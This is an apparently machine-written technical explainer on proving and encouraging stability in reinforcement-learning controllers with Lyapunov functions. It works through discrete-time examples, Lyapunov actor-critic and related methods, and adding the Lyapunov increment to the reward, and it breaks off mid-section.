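# Training reinforcement-learning controllers with the change in a Lyapunov function

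## Stability of a feedback loop and Lyapunov's test for it

A feedback controller reads the condition of a machine at short intervals and picks each command from the latest reading. Autopilots and household thermostats work this way. Engineers traditionally design such controllers from equations that describe the machine. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, finds them by trial and error instead. A program tries commands, usually in simulation, receives a numerical score, and adjusts a neural network to improve the score. The resulting controllers can be impressive, but they seldom come with a proof that the machine will reach the desired condition and stay there. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) write that reinforcement learning is the de facto method for making humanoid robots walk, but that stability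 analysis of the resulting controllers is lacking.

The standard way to prove stability goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who defended a thesis on the stability of motion in 1892. One assigns each state of the machine an energy-like number that is zero only at the target, then shows that the number falls at every step. The change in the number over one control step is its increment. A negative increment is evidence of progress towards the target, so the increment can also serve as a training signal. A learning algorithm can reward actions that lower the number or penalise a network whose actions raise it.

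### States, policies and closed loops

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the action, determines what happens next. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, these are the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. The dynamics are a function f that gives the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the state and u_t the action at step t. The target is the state 0, since shifting the coordinates can put any other target there.

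A feedback controller is a rule π, called the policy in reinforcement learning, that maps the current state to an action. Open-loop control instead applies a sequence of actions computed in advance, so it cannot correct for disturbances such as a gust of wind. Substituting the policy u_t = π(x_t) into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), in which each state determines the next. Stability is a property of the policy and the dynamics together, so the same policy can be stable on one machine and unstable on another.

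A system with a single state variable will do for most of what follows:

x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t.

Without control, the state grows by 20% at each step. With the controller u = −kx, where the gain k is constant, the closed loop is x_{t+1} = (1.2 − k)x_t. If k = 0.7, the state halves at each step.

The controller can bring the system to the target and keep it there only if the target is a rest point, or equilibrium, of the closed loop, meaning f(0, π(0)) = 0. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition automatically. If training leaves a small constant in the output, say u = −0.7x + 0.1, the example settles at 0.2 instead of 0. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) guarantees the condition by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the input that keeps the system at rest there.

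### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

The designer chooses a cost c(x, u) for each step, for instance x² plus a charge for large actions. Much of the literature speaks of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. The policy should make the total cost small over a long run, and to keep an endless sum finite the usual objective scales down later costs by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

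J(x_0) = c(x_0, u_0) + γc(x_1, u_1) + γ²c(x_2, u_2) + …

With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead is weighted at about 37%. The sum can be written recursively as the Bellman equation, J(x) = c(x, π(x)) + γJ(f(x, π(x))). The total cost from state x is the cost of the current step plus the discounted total cost from the next state.

Actor-critic algorithms use this recursion to train two functions: the actor, which is the policy π, and the critic, which estimates J. After each step, the algorithm stores the state, the action, the cost and the next state. It updates the critic by adjusting its weights to narrow the gap between J(x_t) and c_t + γJ(x_{t+1}). It updates the actor by shifting the policy's weights in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, c_t + γJ(x_{t+1}). This requires predicting the next state, so many algorithms avoid the need for a model by giving the critic the action as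 a second input. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, train a simulated running robot this way, drawing 256 stored transitions at random for each update from a buffer of up to 100,000. The robot learns to run after roughly 200,000 steps.

### Why a low cost in training does not establish stability

This procedure includes no explicit stability requirement. Vernade and colleagues point out that a designer who wants stability has to express it through the costs, and that the system may still be unstable during learning.

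Discounting alone can make the optimal policy unstable. In the one-variable example with cost x² + 10u² and γ = 0.5, the policy with the lowest discounted cost is u = −0.144x, which gives the closed loop x_{t+1} = 1.056x_t. The state grows without bound because control adds to the cost immediately, while the penalty for not acting comes late enough to be heavily discounted. With γ = 0.99 and the same costs, the optimal policy is u = −0.48x, and the state shrinks by 28% a step.

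A finite discounted cost does not guarantee stability. If the closed loop multiplies the state by a at each step, a quadratic cost scales as a^{2t} and the discount as γ^t, so the total is finite whenever √γ·|a| < 1, while stability requires |a| < 1. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves the counterpart for linear systems with many variables. It shows that, under its assumptions, the discounted cost is finite exactly when √γ times the closed-loop matrix is stable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable system that is stable without control but that the cost-optimal controller makes unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. Practitioners rarely discount so steeply, and for linear systems of this kind a γ close enough to 1 makes the optimal controller stable, but that result does not directly cover the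 approximation to it that training produces.

The cost may also not depend on whether the state settles. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three algorithms on simulated control tasks and then measured how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Dreamer V3 scored well, but its closed loop never came to rest. The state circled chaotically inside the region of high reward, and two runs that began 0.0001 apart ended up on quite different paths. The other two algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced converging trajectories on the same task, so a high score is not enough to tell whether the state settles.

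Training runs start from only some states, usually on a model of the machine. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two networks to balance a pendulum on a cart, one on a simplified linear model and the other on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment. A network earned a point for each step that the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright. Both networks reached the 1,950 steps, about 20 seconds, at which training ended. On the real cart, the network trained on the linear model failed in three runs out of five, and in the other two the cart shook back and forth without settling. The network trained on the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

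Xu and Tran then simulated 80,979 starting states, spread far more widely than those used in training. The network trained on the detailed model succeeded from 57% of them. The other network succeeded from 20% on the detailed model and from 33% on the model it had trained on. These percentages are rough because the sampling concentrated on neighbourhoods of starts that had already worked. Even so, the second network had met its training threshold and still failed from about two thirds of the starts when tested on its own training model.

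### What stability means

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, collect the definitions for systems that move in steps. For the closed loop x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) with equilibrium 0, and writing ‖x‖ for the distance of x from 0:

- The equilibrium is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x_0‖ < δ implies ‖x_t‖ < ε at all later steps.
- It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and, for some δ > 0, every start with ‖x_0‖ < δ leads to x_t → 0.
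- It is exponentially stable if there are constants C > 0 and ρ < 1 such that ‖x_t‖ ≤ Cρ^t‖x_0‖ for all starts within some fixed distance of 0.
- The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which x_t → 0.

Asymptotic stability requires both stability and convergence, because convergence does not imply stability. A closed loop could drive the state a fixed distance away, however close to the target it started, before bringing it back. An aircraft that behaved this way would be of little use, even though it always reached the target in the end.

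The region of attraction matters because most real controllers work only within limits. Suppose the motor in the example cannot deliver more than 1 unit, so the controller with k = 0.7 outputs −0.7x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. From x = 4, the state goes to 3.8, then 3.56, and on towards 0. From x = 6, it goes to 6.2, then 6.44, and keeps moving away from 0. From x = 5, it stays at 5. The target is still exponentially stable, with the region of attraction −5 < x < 5.

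### Lyapunov's theorem in discrete time

Checking these definitions directly would mean following every trajectory forever. Lyapunov's theorem replaces that with a condition on single steps. Write F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the closed loop, and suppose F is continuous with F(0) = 0. Let V be a continuous function on the state space with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else; such a V is positive definite. Its increment is

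ΔV(x) = V(F(x)) − V(x).

For any number c > 0, the states with V(x) ≤ c form a level set. If this set is bounded and ΔV(x) < 0 at every state in it except 0, then 0 is asymptotically stable and the level set lies inside the region of attraction. Bof and colleagues prove the version for states near the target. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) states the version for level sets and compares the motion to going downhill.

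A trajectory that starts in the level set V ≤ c never leaves it, because V decreases at every step. Since V cannot fall below zero, its values approach some limit v. If v were positive, the trajectory would stay among the states with v ≤ V(x) ≤ c, a closed and bounded set that excludes the target. The decrease in V per step is continuous and strictly positive on this set, so it has a positive minimum η. Every step would then reduce V by at least η, and V would eventually become negative, which is impossible. Hence V tends to 0, and so does the state. Stability follows in a similar way. On the part of the level set outside any small ball around 0, V has a positive minimum m, so a trajectory that starts with V below m can never leave the ball.

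For the running example take V = x². Then

ΔV = (1.2 − k)²x² − x² = ((1.2 − k)² − 1)x²,

which is negative for every x ≠ 0 exactly when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, that is, when k is between 0.2 and 2.2.

| Gain k | Closed loop | ΔV | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t | +0.44x² | diverges |
| 0.2 | x_{t+1} = x_t | 0 | stays where it starts |
| 0.7 | x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t | −0.75x² | halves each step |
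| 1.2 | x_{t+1} = 0 | −x² | reaches 0 in one step |
| 2.2 | x_{t+1} = −x_t | 0 | alternates forever |
| 3 | x_{t+1} = −1.8x_t | +2.24x² | diverges, alternating in sign |

Each condition on V excludes a real failure. Without positivity, V = −x² would pass the test for the uncontrolled system, because it falls by 0.44x² a step even as the state diverges. Continuity at the target ensures that V is small for starting states close to 0. If V jumped from 0 to 1 there, a starting state next to the target could have as large a V as one far away, and a falling V would not keep the state near the target.

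The condition that the level set be bounded is the subtlest. The function V = x²/(1 + x⁴/625) increases with |x| up to |x| = 5 and then decreases towards 0. With the motor again limited to 1 unit, the state moves inwards if 0 < |x| < 5 and outwards if |x| > 5, so V falls over time in both cases. The set V ≤ 10 consists of the states with |x| below about 3.5 and those with |x| above about 7.1. V falls strictly at every one of them except 0, but the outer states never return to 0. The level set is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it.

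The decrease must also hold throughout the level set. With V = x² and the limited motor, any c below 25 works, but c = 25 fails because the set then includes the states ±5, where the loop stands still. Because a single bad state can hold a trajectory forever, Li and colleagues stress that the condition has to hold over a whole continuous domain, which is a different standard from high accuracy on a test set. Establishing this from finitely many tested states requires grids and margins.

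If we know only that ΔV ≤ 0, the target is stable but the state need not converge to it. In the table, the state stays where it is at k = 0.2 and alternates between x and −x at k = 2.2. Bof and colleagues give the discrete form of LaSalle's theorem, by which asymptotic stability still holds if no trajectory other than the target itself can remain among the states where ΔV = 0. For example, consider a two-variable loop that sends (p, q) to (q, 0.5p), with V = p² + q². Then ΔV = −0.75p², which is zero whenever p = 0. But from (0, q) with q ≠ 0, the next state is (q, 0), and V falls on the step after that, so the state converges to the target.

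A stronger condition on the decrease in V also guarantees a rate of convergence. If V lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖² and ΔV ≤ −κV for some decay rate κ between 0 and 1, then V shrinks at least as fast as (1 − κ)^t and the target is exponentially stable. For k = 0.7, κ = 0.75. Bof and colleagues show that, for smooth dynamics, every exponentially stable closed loop has a Lyapunov function of this kind. If a candidate V fails the test, the loop may still be stable, because a different V might pass, though finding one is a separate problem.

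### Control Lyapunov functions

The theorem applies only once a policy is fixed. A control Lyapunov function is a V for a system whose policy has not yet been chosen, such that at every state other than the target, some available action makes V fall. Olkin and colleagues use a form in which the best available action must achieve ΔV ≤ −κV. In the running example, V = x² qualifies. At x = 1, any action between −2.2 and −0.2 lowers V, and −1.2 brings it to zero in one step. With the motor limited to 1 unit, no action lowers V once |x| reaches 5, so V qualifies only where |x| < 5.

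This range of acceptable actions makes the concept attractive for learning, because the algorithm can choose among them by other criteria, such as effort. It also means that having a control Lyapunov function does not show whether a particular policy stabilizes the system. In the example system, V = x² is a control Lyapunov function whether the trained gain is 0.7 or 3.

### The increment and the derivative

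Much of control theory works in continuous time, where the dynamics give a rate of change, ẋ = g(x, u), and the test uses the derivative V̇ = ∇V(x)·g(x, u) in place of ΔV. The two tests can disagree. The system ẋ = 0.2x + u, advanced in steps of length h by the simple rule x_{t+1} = x_t + h(0.2x_t + u_t), becomes the running example when h = 1. With u = −kx and V = x²,

V̇ = −2(k − 0.2)x², while ΔV = −2h(k − 0.2)x² + h²(k − 0.2)²x².

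The derivative is negative for every k above 0.2. The increment has an extra term that grows with the square of the step and penalizes overshoot, so it is negative only for k between 0.2 and 0.2 + 2/h. At k = 3 and h = 1, the derivative is −5.6x² and the increment is +2.24x². A shorter step widens the range of k over which the two agree, and with h = 0.1 the upper limit is 20.2. Vernade and colleagues encounter the same extra terms in adaptive control, where discrete-time proofs typically require small adjustment steps or similar precautions.

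A discrete-time trajectory can jump out of a region without passing through its boundary, unlike a continuous one. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) constructs a valid Lyapunov function for a simple linear system. No level set of this function has the shape of a ball, even a distorted one. A discrete-time check should therefore cover every state with V ≤ c, including any detached pieces of that set, because the next state may land in one of them.

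For reinforcement learning, the increment ΔV is more practical than the derivative V̇, which requires the gradient of V and the system's rate of change. Computing ΔV takes the value of V at two successive states, and an actor-critic algorithm already stores both.

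## Choosing the function whose change is measured

The increment is informative only if V suits the system. Consider a cart on a frictionless track with position p and speed v. The controller sets the acceleration u every 0.1 seconds, so p becomes p + 0.1v and v becomes v + 0.1u. If V is the obvious candidate, the squared distance p² + v² from the target, then no action lowers it when the cart is standing still away from the target. The position stays the same over the next step whatever u is, and the speed can only move away from zero, so the increment is 0.01u². An algorithm that penalized every increase in V would therefore train the cart to stay where it is.

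The function V = p² + pv + v² works better. From the same state, u = −5p gives the cart a velocity of −0.5p, and V drops from p² to 0.75p². The extra term pv is negative when the cart moves towards the target, so starting to move that way already lowers V. At every state except the target, some action lowers V, so V is a control Lyapunov function.

Few systems are simple enough for designers to guess a Lyapunov function. For the rest, they derive a candidate from a model, use the critic that reinforcement learning already trains, or train a separate network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions.

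### Candidates designed from a model

For a mechanical system, the natural starting point is its physical energy. A hanging pendulum with friction loses energy whenever it moves, and since it cannot stay at rest at a turning point, LaSalle's theorem gives asymptotic stability. If the pendulum must stand upright, its energy cannot serve as the Lyapunov function, because the upright position has more energy than the hanging one.

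Energy can also fail as a Lyapunov function in simulation when it works for the real system. For a unit mass on a unit spring, energy is proportional to x² + v², where x is position and v is velocity. Euler's method simulates this system by adding h times the rate of change to each variable at each step. Whenever v = 0, a step leaves the position unchanged and makes the velocity −hx, so x² + v² rises by h²x². This happens even with friction, which would make a real spring lose energy.

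For a linear closed loop x_{t+1} = Ax_t and a chosen positive definite matrix Q, solving the Lyapunov equation AᵀPA − P = −Q for P gives the function V = xᵀPx. Then ΔV = −xᵀQx, and P is positive definite whenever the loop is stable. In the running example with k = 0.7 and Q = 1, V = 1.33x², which falls by x² at each step. The Riccati equation gives both a V and a policy. Its solution gives the lowest undiscounted quadratic cost from each state, and the policy that achieves this cost is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). For the cost x² + 10u², the running example has V = 6.86x² and u = −0.49x, and V falls by 3.38x² at each step.

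Such candidates need no training, and algebra is enough to check that they decrease on the model. But most machines are not linear, and Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that LQR's guarantee holds only in a small neighbourhood of the target, where the linear approximation is accurate. A standard method for nonlinear systems is to search for a polynomial V that can be written as a sum of squares, but the computation grows quickly with the size of the problem and is numerically delicate. Some very simple systems are asymptotically stable from every starting state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

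No general procedure exists for constructing a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system, though Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, note that constructive methods exist for robot arms and walking robots. For a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom, they derived a candidate function from a highly simplified linear model, then added the function's increment to the cost and relied on reinforcement learning to make up for the model's errors. *LC-SAC* (2026) obtains its control Lyapunov function from Koopman operator theory, which describes nonlinear dynamics as linear dynamics acting on functions of the state. In all these cases the function decreases under the model's dynamics, and whether it also decreases on the machine depends on how well the model matches the machine.

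### The critic as a candidate

The critic costs nothing extra. If each step's cost is positive everywhere except at the target, where the system rests at no cost, then the discounted cost J that the critic estimates is positive definite. Its increment follows from the Bellman equation. Since J(x_t) = c_t + γJ(x_{t+1}), the next value is (J(x_t) − c_t)/γ, and subtracting J(x_t) gives the identity that Westenbroek and colleagues build on:

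J(x_{t+1}) − J(x_t) = (1/γ)(−c_t + (1 − γ)J(x_t)).

Without discounting (γ = 1), the second term disappears and J falls by exactly the cost of the current step. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the conditions under which this makes J a Lyapunov function on the whole state space. The dynamics and the cost must be continuous, the cost must grow at least as fast as some increasing, unbounded function of the distance to the target, and J must not exceed another such function that is zero at the target.

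With discounting, (1 − γ)J(x_t) is a weighted average of the present and all later costs, with weights (1 − γ)γ^t that sum to one. J therefore falls only if the present cost exceeds that average. The running example with cost x² + 10u² shows both outcomes. Each row of the table uses the optimal policy for its discount factor.

| γ | Value function J | Closed loop | Increment of J |
|---|---|---|---|
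| 0.5 | 2.73x² | x_{t+1} = 1.056x_t | +0.31x² |
| 0.9 | 6.11x² | x_{t+1} = 0.774x_t | −2.45x² |
| 1 | 6.86x² | x_{t+1} = 0.712x_t | −3.38x² |

At γ = 0.5 the state diverges even though J is finite. The threshold for divergence is γ ≈ 0.59, where the optimal policy keeps the state constant.

In this example a rising J correctly indicates divergence, but with two or more state variables J can rise even when the closed loop is stable. Consider a closed loop that sends (p, q) to (0.5p + 5q, 0.5q), with cost p² + q². It is exponentially stable, but a state starting at (0, 1) first moves to (5, 0.5). With γ = 0.9, J rises from 60.5 to 66.1 on that step because the present cost of 1 is far below the costs that follow. With γ = 0.99, J falls from every state of the same loop.

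How close to 1 does γ have to be? Westenbroek and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Split the cost into a state part Q(x) and an action part. Suppose the optimal J is at most C·Q(x), and the policy's own J exceeds the optimum by at most e·Q(x). Then the policy is asymptotically stabilizing if

C + e < 1/(1 − γ).

A system that can be stabilized at low cost has a small C and tolerates a lower discount factor or a worse policy. In the running example at γ = 0.9, C is 6.11, so every policy whose discounted cost is at most kx² for some k below 10 qualifies. These policies have gains from 0.23 to 0.91, whereas the loop is stable for gains from 0.2 to 2.2. The condition is conservative partly because it ignores the action cost.

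Many reinforcement-learning problems do not meet these requirements. Pfrommer and colleagues note that practitioners choose rewards to encourage particular behaviour, so the resulting value functions are often not Lyapunov functions. For example, under the cart-pole reward that Xu and Tran used, a policy that stays inside the rewarded band has the same value whether the pole settles or keeps swaying.

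The identity also holds only for the exact J, whereas training yields an approximation. If the Bellman equation is off by b at some state, the increment is off by b/γ. The true decrease shrinks to zero near the target, so even a small error can reverse the increment's sign there. In the running example at γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 is enough to make the increment positive for |x| below about 0.07. A critic can therefore be accurate on average but fail as a Lyapunov function near the target, where the controller should settle.

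One response is to constrain the critic's updates so that it satisfies the decrease condition. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (2024) does this and switches to a fallback policy when no suitable update exists, so it needs such a policy to be available. A successor, *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026), aims to work without one.

### Networks trained on the Lyapunov conditions

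A separate network frees V from the cost altogether. Chang, Roohi and Gao train one by minimizing what they call the Lyapunov risk. It averages the violations of the Lyapunov conditions over sampled states:

risk = mean of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))] + V(0)².

The first term penalizes negative values of V, the second penalizes states where V rises, and the last pushes V to zero at the target. Gradient descent adjusts the network and the controller together. This version works in continuous time and needs the system's equations to compute V̇. V can start from random weights, but the controller starts from the LQR solution because random starting values rarely lead to a good controller.

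Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so do some other functions, such as V = 0, which carries no information. A network can also satisfy the conditions at all the samples but violate them in between. Chang and colleagues therefore add a falsifier, a solver that searches the whole region except a tiny ball around the target for violations. They add any violations it finds to the training data and stop when the solver proves that none remain. On tasks such as drone landing and balancing a jointed robot, this method established significantly larger regions of attraction than LQR or sums of squares did.

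Later designs build some of the conditions into the network or the loss. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that equal zero at the target by construction. Its risk is in discrete time and uses the increment of V instead of V̇. It also requires V to exceed a small multiple of the distance to the target, up to a cap, and to fall by at least a margin m. The first requirement rules out the flat solution. *PolarNet* (2026) uses an architecture in which V has a single critical point. This matters in continuous time because V̇ is zero wherever the slope of V is zero, so a dip or a saddle away from the target would disqualify V.

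A requirement that V fall by a fixed margin m cannot be met at states where V is already smaller than m. With V = x² and m = 0.01, these are the states with |x| < 0.1. Training with such a margin therefore never reaches zero risk around the target, even with a perfect controller.

Reinforcement learning usually has no equations for V̇, so Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, estimate the change in V from sampled trajectories. Their method, POLYC, is on-policy, meaning that every update uses data from the current policy. Collecting new data for each update is burdensome on real hardware, and they left learning from older data to future work.

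### The Lyapunov actor-critic

*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines the critic with the Lyapunov condition in a form that can reuse old data. Its method, the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), trains a network L(x, u) that takes a state and an action. The network's output is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. Its training target is either the discounted cost-to-go or the sum of the costs over the next N steps.

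The policy then has to satisfy a constraint on the average increment over stored transitions:

mean of [L(x_{t+1}, π(x_{t+1})) − L(x_t, u_t) + αc_t] ≤ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The algorithm multiplies the left-hand side by a penalty weight λ and raises λ for as long as the constraint fails. A second constraint keeps the actions random enough to explore. Only the first term depends on the policy being trained, so each update shifts the policy towards actions that lower L at the next state. There is no separate term for minimizing the cost, which influences the policy only through L and αc.

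In a deterministic loop, the sum of the next N costs changes by c(x_{t+N}) − c(x_t) at each step, because it loses its first term and gains a new last one. The sum is a Lyapunov function if the cost N steps ahead is always below the present cost. For the two-variable loop above, which first swings outwards, a sum of six costs falls from every state, but a sum of five does not. A longer sum allows the cost to rise for longer before it falls, but is also harder to predict in a noisy system.

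Han and colleagues tested LAC in simulation on cart-pole balancing, four robot tasks and controlling protein levels in synthetic gene networks. They trained each algorithm ten times per task. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions, reached similar costs on four of the tasks but did not always learn to control the gene networks. On the gene networks, all LAC trajectories from 20 random starts converged to the reference, while those under SAC diverged or kept oscillating around it. LAC's policies were also more robust to changed pole lengths and to disturbances on several tasks, even though the comparison left out the SAC runs that had failed to converge. The two were equally reliable on a robot-arm reaching task.

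On the cart-pole, Han and colleagues compared Lyapunov candidates that sum the cost over 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps with the infinite-horizon value function. All reached comparable costs, but policies trained with longer horizons let the pole fall more often when a sudden push of 80 to 150 newtons hit the cart. Han and colleagues still recommend the value function for complicated systems, where it generally performed better.

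None of this protects the system while the controller learns. Thorat, Singh and Nayek (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control*, trained LAC to damp a simulated structure during earthquakes. In training, the controller's initially random forces produced accelerations far above those of the uncontrolled structure. Adding half the output of an LQR controller to the learned action reduced these accelerations considerably, even though the LQR controller was designed using a badly wrong model.

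### What an average decrease leaves open

Lyapunov's theorem requires L to decrease at every state, whereas LAC checks only its average change. Han and colleagues justify this with their own theorem. Suppose L lies between two positive multiples of the cost, and its mean increment is at most −α times the mean cost, with both means taken over the states the policy visits in the long run. Then the expected cost tends to zero from every starting state in a given region. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of visited states converges to a unique limit.

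This condition is much harder to meet than it looks. The increments along a trajectory add up to the last value of L minus the first, so if L stays bounded, their average over N steps tends to zero as N grows. The inequality can then hold in the long run only if the average cost is zero, so the condition nearly assumes the conclusion. The conclusion is also weaker than asymptotic stability, because it requires the average cost to converge but does not require states that start near the target to stay near it.

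In practice the average covers finite episodes, so the inequality can hold for a loop that never settles. Suppose a loop halves |x| until it reaches 1 and then alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Let L and c both be x², let α = 0.5, and start at x = 16. Over 100 steps the mean increment is −2.55 and the mean cost is 4.36. The inequality holds (−2.55 + 2.18 = −0.37) because the early descent from 16 outweighs the cost of the oscillation. Over 1,000 steps the mean increment is −0.26 and the mean cost is 1.34, so the inequality fails.

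The average change in V can also be negative even though the system diverges from some of the sampled states. In the running example with gain 0.7 and the motor limited to 1 unit, V = x² changes by −1.56 at x = 4 and by +2.44 at x = 6. If two thirds of the samples are at 4 and one third at 6, the mean change is −0.23, yet every trajectory from 6 diverges. Penalizing each rise separately, as the Lyapunov risk does, avoids this cancellation but still covers only the sampled states.

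### Learning from older data

Training V on stored transitions would fit it to a closed loop that no longer exists, because each transition shows what happened under the action that an earlier policy chose. In the running example, a transition stored when the gain was 0 goes from x = 1 to 1.2, so x² rises by 0.44. Under the current gain of 0.7, x² would fall by 0.75 from the same state.

Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, combine LAC's remedy with the Lyapunov risk. Their network also takes the action as an input, and they compute the increment as L(x_{t+1}, π(x_{t+1})) − L(x_t, u_t), using the stored action at the first state and the current policy's action at the second. Unlike LAC's critic, the network need not approximate a cost-to-go. The loss includes a minimum rate of decrease, which causes the same difficulty near the target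 as other fixed margins, so they propose training with the minimum rate but judging stability without it. The policy is penalized only where L falls too slowly.

Gill and Constantiescu added this to SAC and tested the resulting algorithm on a standard task in which a weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright. Over ten random seeds and 100,000 steps, their algorithm earned the highest reward and learned fastest among five algorithms, including SAC, LAC and POLYC. It also settled closest to upright, and its L violated the decrease condition less often along simulated trajectories than the functions from LAC and POLYC. They also combined the same idea with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. On a simulated quadrotor, this version matched POLYC's final reward in fewer steps. They tuned the two new settings by hand, did not measure the bias that remains from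 old data, and state that the method lacks theoretical support.

### Requiring a decrease over several steps

A single step gives a weak signal when V is still inaccurate or the data are noisy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, therefore compare states up to n − 1 steps apart. If V loses at least a fraction κ at every step, then after k steps

V(x_{t+k}) ≤ (1 − κ)^k V(x_t).

They also require V to lie between ‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², and set κ = 0.15, so the distance to the target after k steps is at most 1.41 × 0.92^k times the original distance. The state may be up to 30% further from the target after one step, but after five it must be closer than it started.

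The algorithm labels each later state in a stored sequence according to whether it meets this bound. The loss penalizes V for exceeding the limit (1 − κ)^k V(x_t) at states that meet the bound, and for staying below the limit at states that do not. The second penalty keeps V from learning to stay below the limit on every recorded trajectory, regardless of whether the behaviour was good or bad. A correction factor reduces the weight of sequences that the current policy would be unlikely to produce. The policy maximizes SAC's usual objective plus a bonus for bringing V below the limit, averaged over k with more weight on the near future.

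Zhang and colleagues trained five algorithms on six simulated tasks with five random seeds each. They then ran each algorithm's best policy from 100 fixed starting states. The table shows the percentage of runs that came within 0.01 of the target or, in the two tracking tasks, of the reference.

| Task | MSACL | LAC | POLYC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
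| Pendulum | 98 | 78 | 69 | 74 | 0 |
| Ducted fan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 94 |
| Two-link robot | 100 | 100 | 60 | 67 | 48 |
| Car tracking a path | 99 | 17 | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Quadrotor tracking a path | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the quadrotor, LAC came within 0.2 of the reference in every run but never within 0.1, and the other three baselines never came within 0.2. Where several methods succeeded, MSACL was usually faster. For example, it brought the two-link robot within 0.01 after an average of 42 steps, compared with 93 for LAC.

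Some of the margin may come from the set-up. LAC trained on a cost that counted only the state, while the reward for the other algorithms included a bonus for being close to the target, which favours the precision that the table measures. Picking the best of five runs also hides how often training fails.

The number of steps, n, strongly affects performance. On the quadrotor, policies trained with n = 1 or n = 5 never came within 0.2 of the reference, those with n = 10 came within 0.05 but not 0.01, and those with n = 15 or n = 20 came within 0.01 every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend n = 20 as a default. But on the ducted fan, n = 20 succeeded in only 95% of runs, the same as plain SAC, and the 100% in the table matches their result for n = 10. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of looking several steps ahead, because the loss as written has no later state to compare when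 n = 1. Setting n = 1 therefore removes the stability term instead of reducing it to a single step.

The required bounds on V also exclude some stable loops. If V lies between ‖x‖² and 2‖x‖² and falls by 15% a step, a step can take the state at most about 30% further from the target. The two-variable loop that sends (0, 1) to (5, 0.5) is exponentially stable, but that first step takes the state to about five times its original distance, so no amount of training can produce a V that meets both conditions. Wider bounds would admit a V for this loop, but they would also count larger excursions as acceptable.

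## Adding the increment to the reward

The methods above learn a Lyapunov function together with the policy. A designer who already has a candidate can do something simpler: add its increment to the cost of each step and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Call this fixed candidate W. The cost of a step becomes

c(x_t, u_t) + W(x_{t+1}) − W(x_t),

so a step that lowers W costs less and a step that raises it costs more.

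The new term rewards each step that decreases the Lyapunov function. Without discounting, the sum of these terms over a whole run depends only on the function's initial and final values. With discounting, the sum also depends on the values in between, so the term's effect on the policy depends heavily on the discount factor.

### What the increments add up to

In the discounted total, W(x_1) appears twice. It enters with weight 1 at the end of the first step and with weight −γ at the start of the second, which leaves 1 − γ. In the same way W(x_2) keeps the weight γ(1 − γ), W(x_3) keeps γ²(1 − γ), and so on. Only W(x_0) appears once, with weight −1. Therefore

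Σ γ^t [W(x_{t+1}) − W(x_t)] = −W(x_0) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^t W(x_{t+1}),

where the sums run over all steps from t = 0 and W must not grow so fast that they diverge.

No policy can change W(x_0), because the starting state is given. The remaining terms are an ordinary state penalty of (1 − γ)W on the state each step leads to. Adding this penalty directly, instead of the increments, would give the same optimal policy. The penalty is large when γ is small and shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1 the increments add up to −W(x_0) for every policy that brings the state to the target, so adding them does not change the optimal policy.

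In the running example, x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t with cost x² + 10u² and γ = 0.5, the optimal closed loop was 1.056x, so the state diverged. With W = 10x², each step incurs an extra cost of 5x² for the state it reaches. Costs at the next step count half as much, so this is equivalent to adding 10x² to that state's own cost. The optimal policy is therefore the one for the cost 11x² + 10u², which is u = −0.565x. The closed loop becomes 0.635x, and the state shrinks by more than a third at each step.

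The table gives the optimal closed loop for other discount factors. Its last column uses a variant of the increment that also discounts W at the next state.

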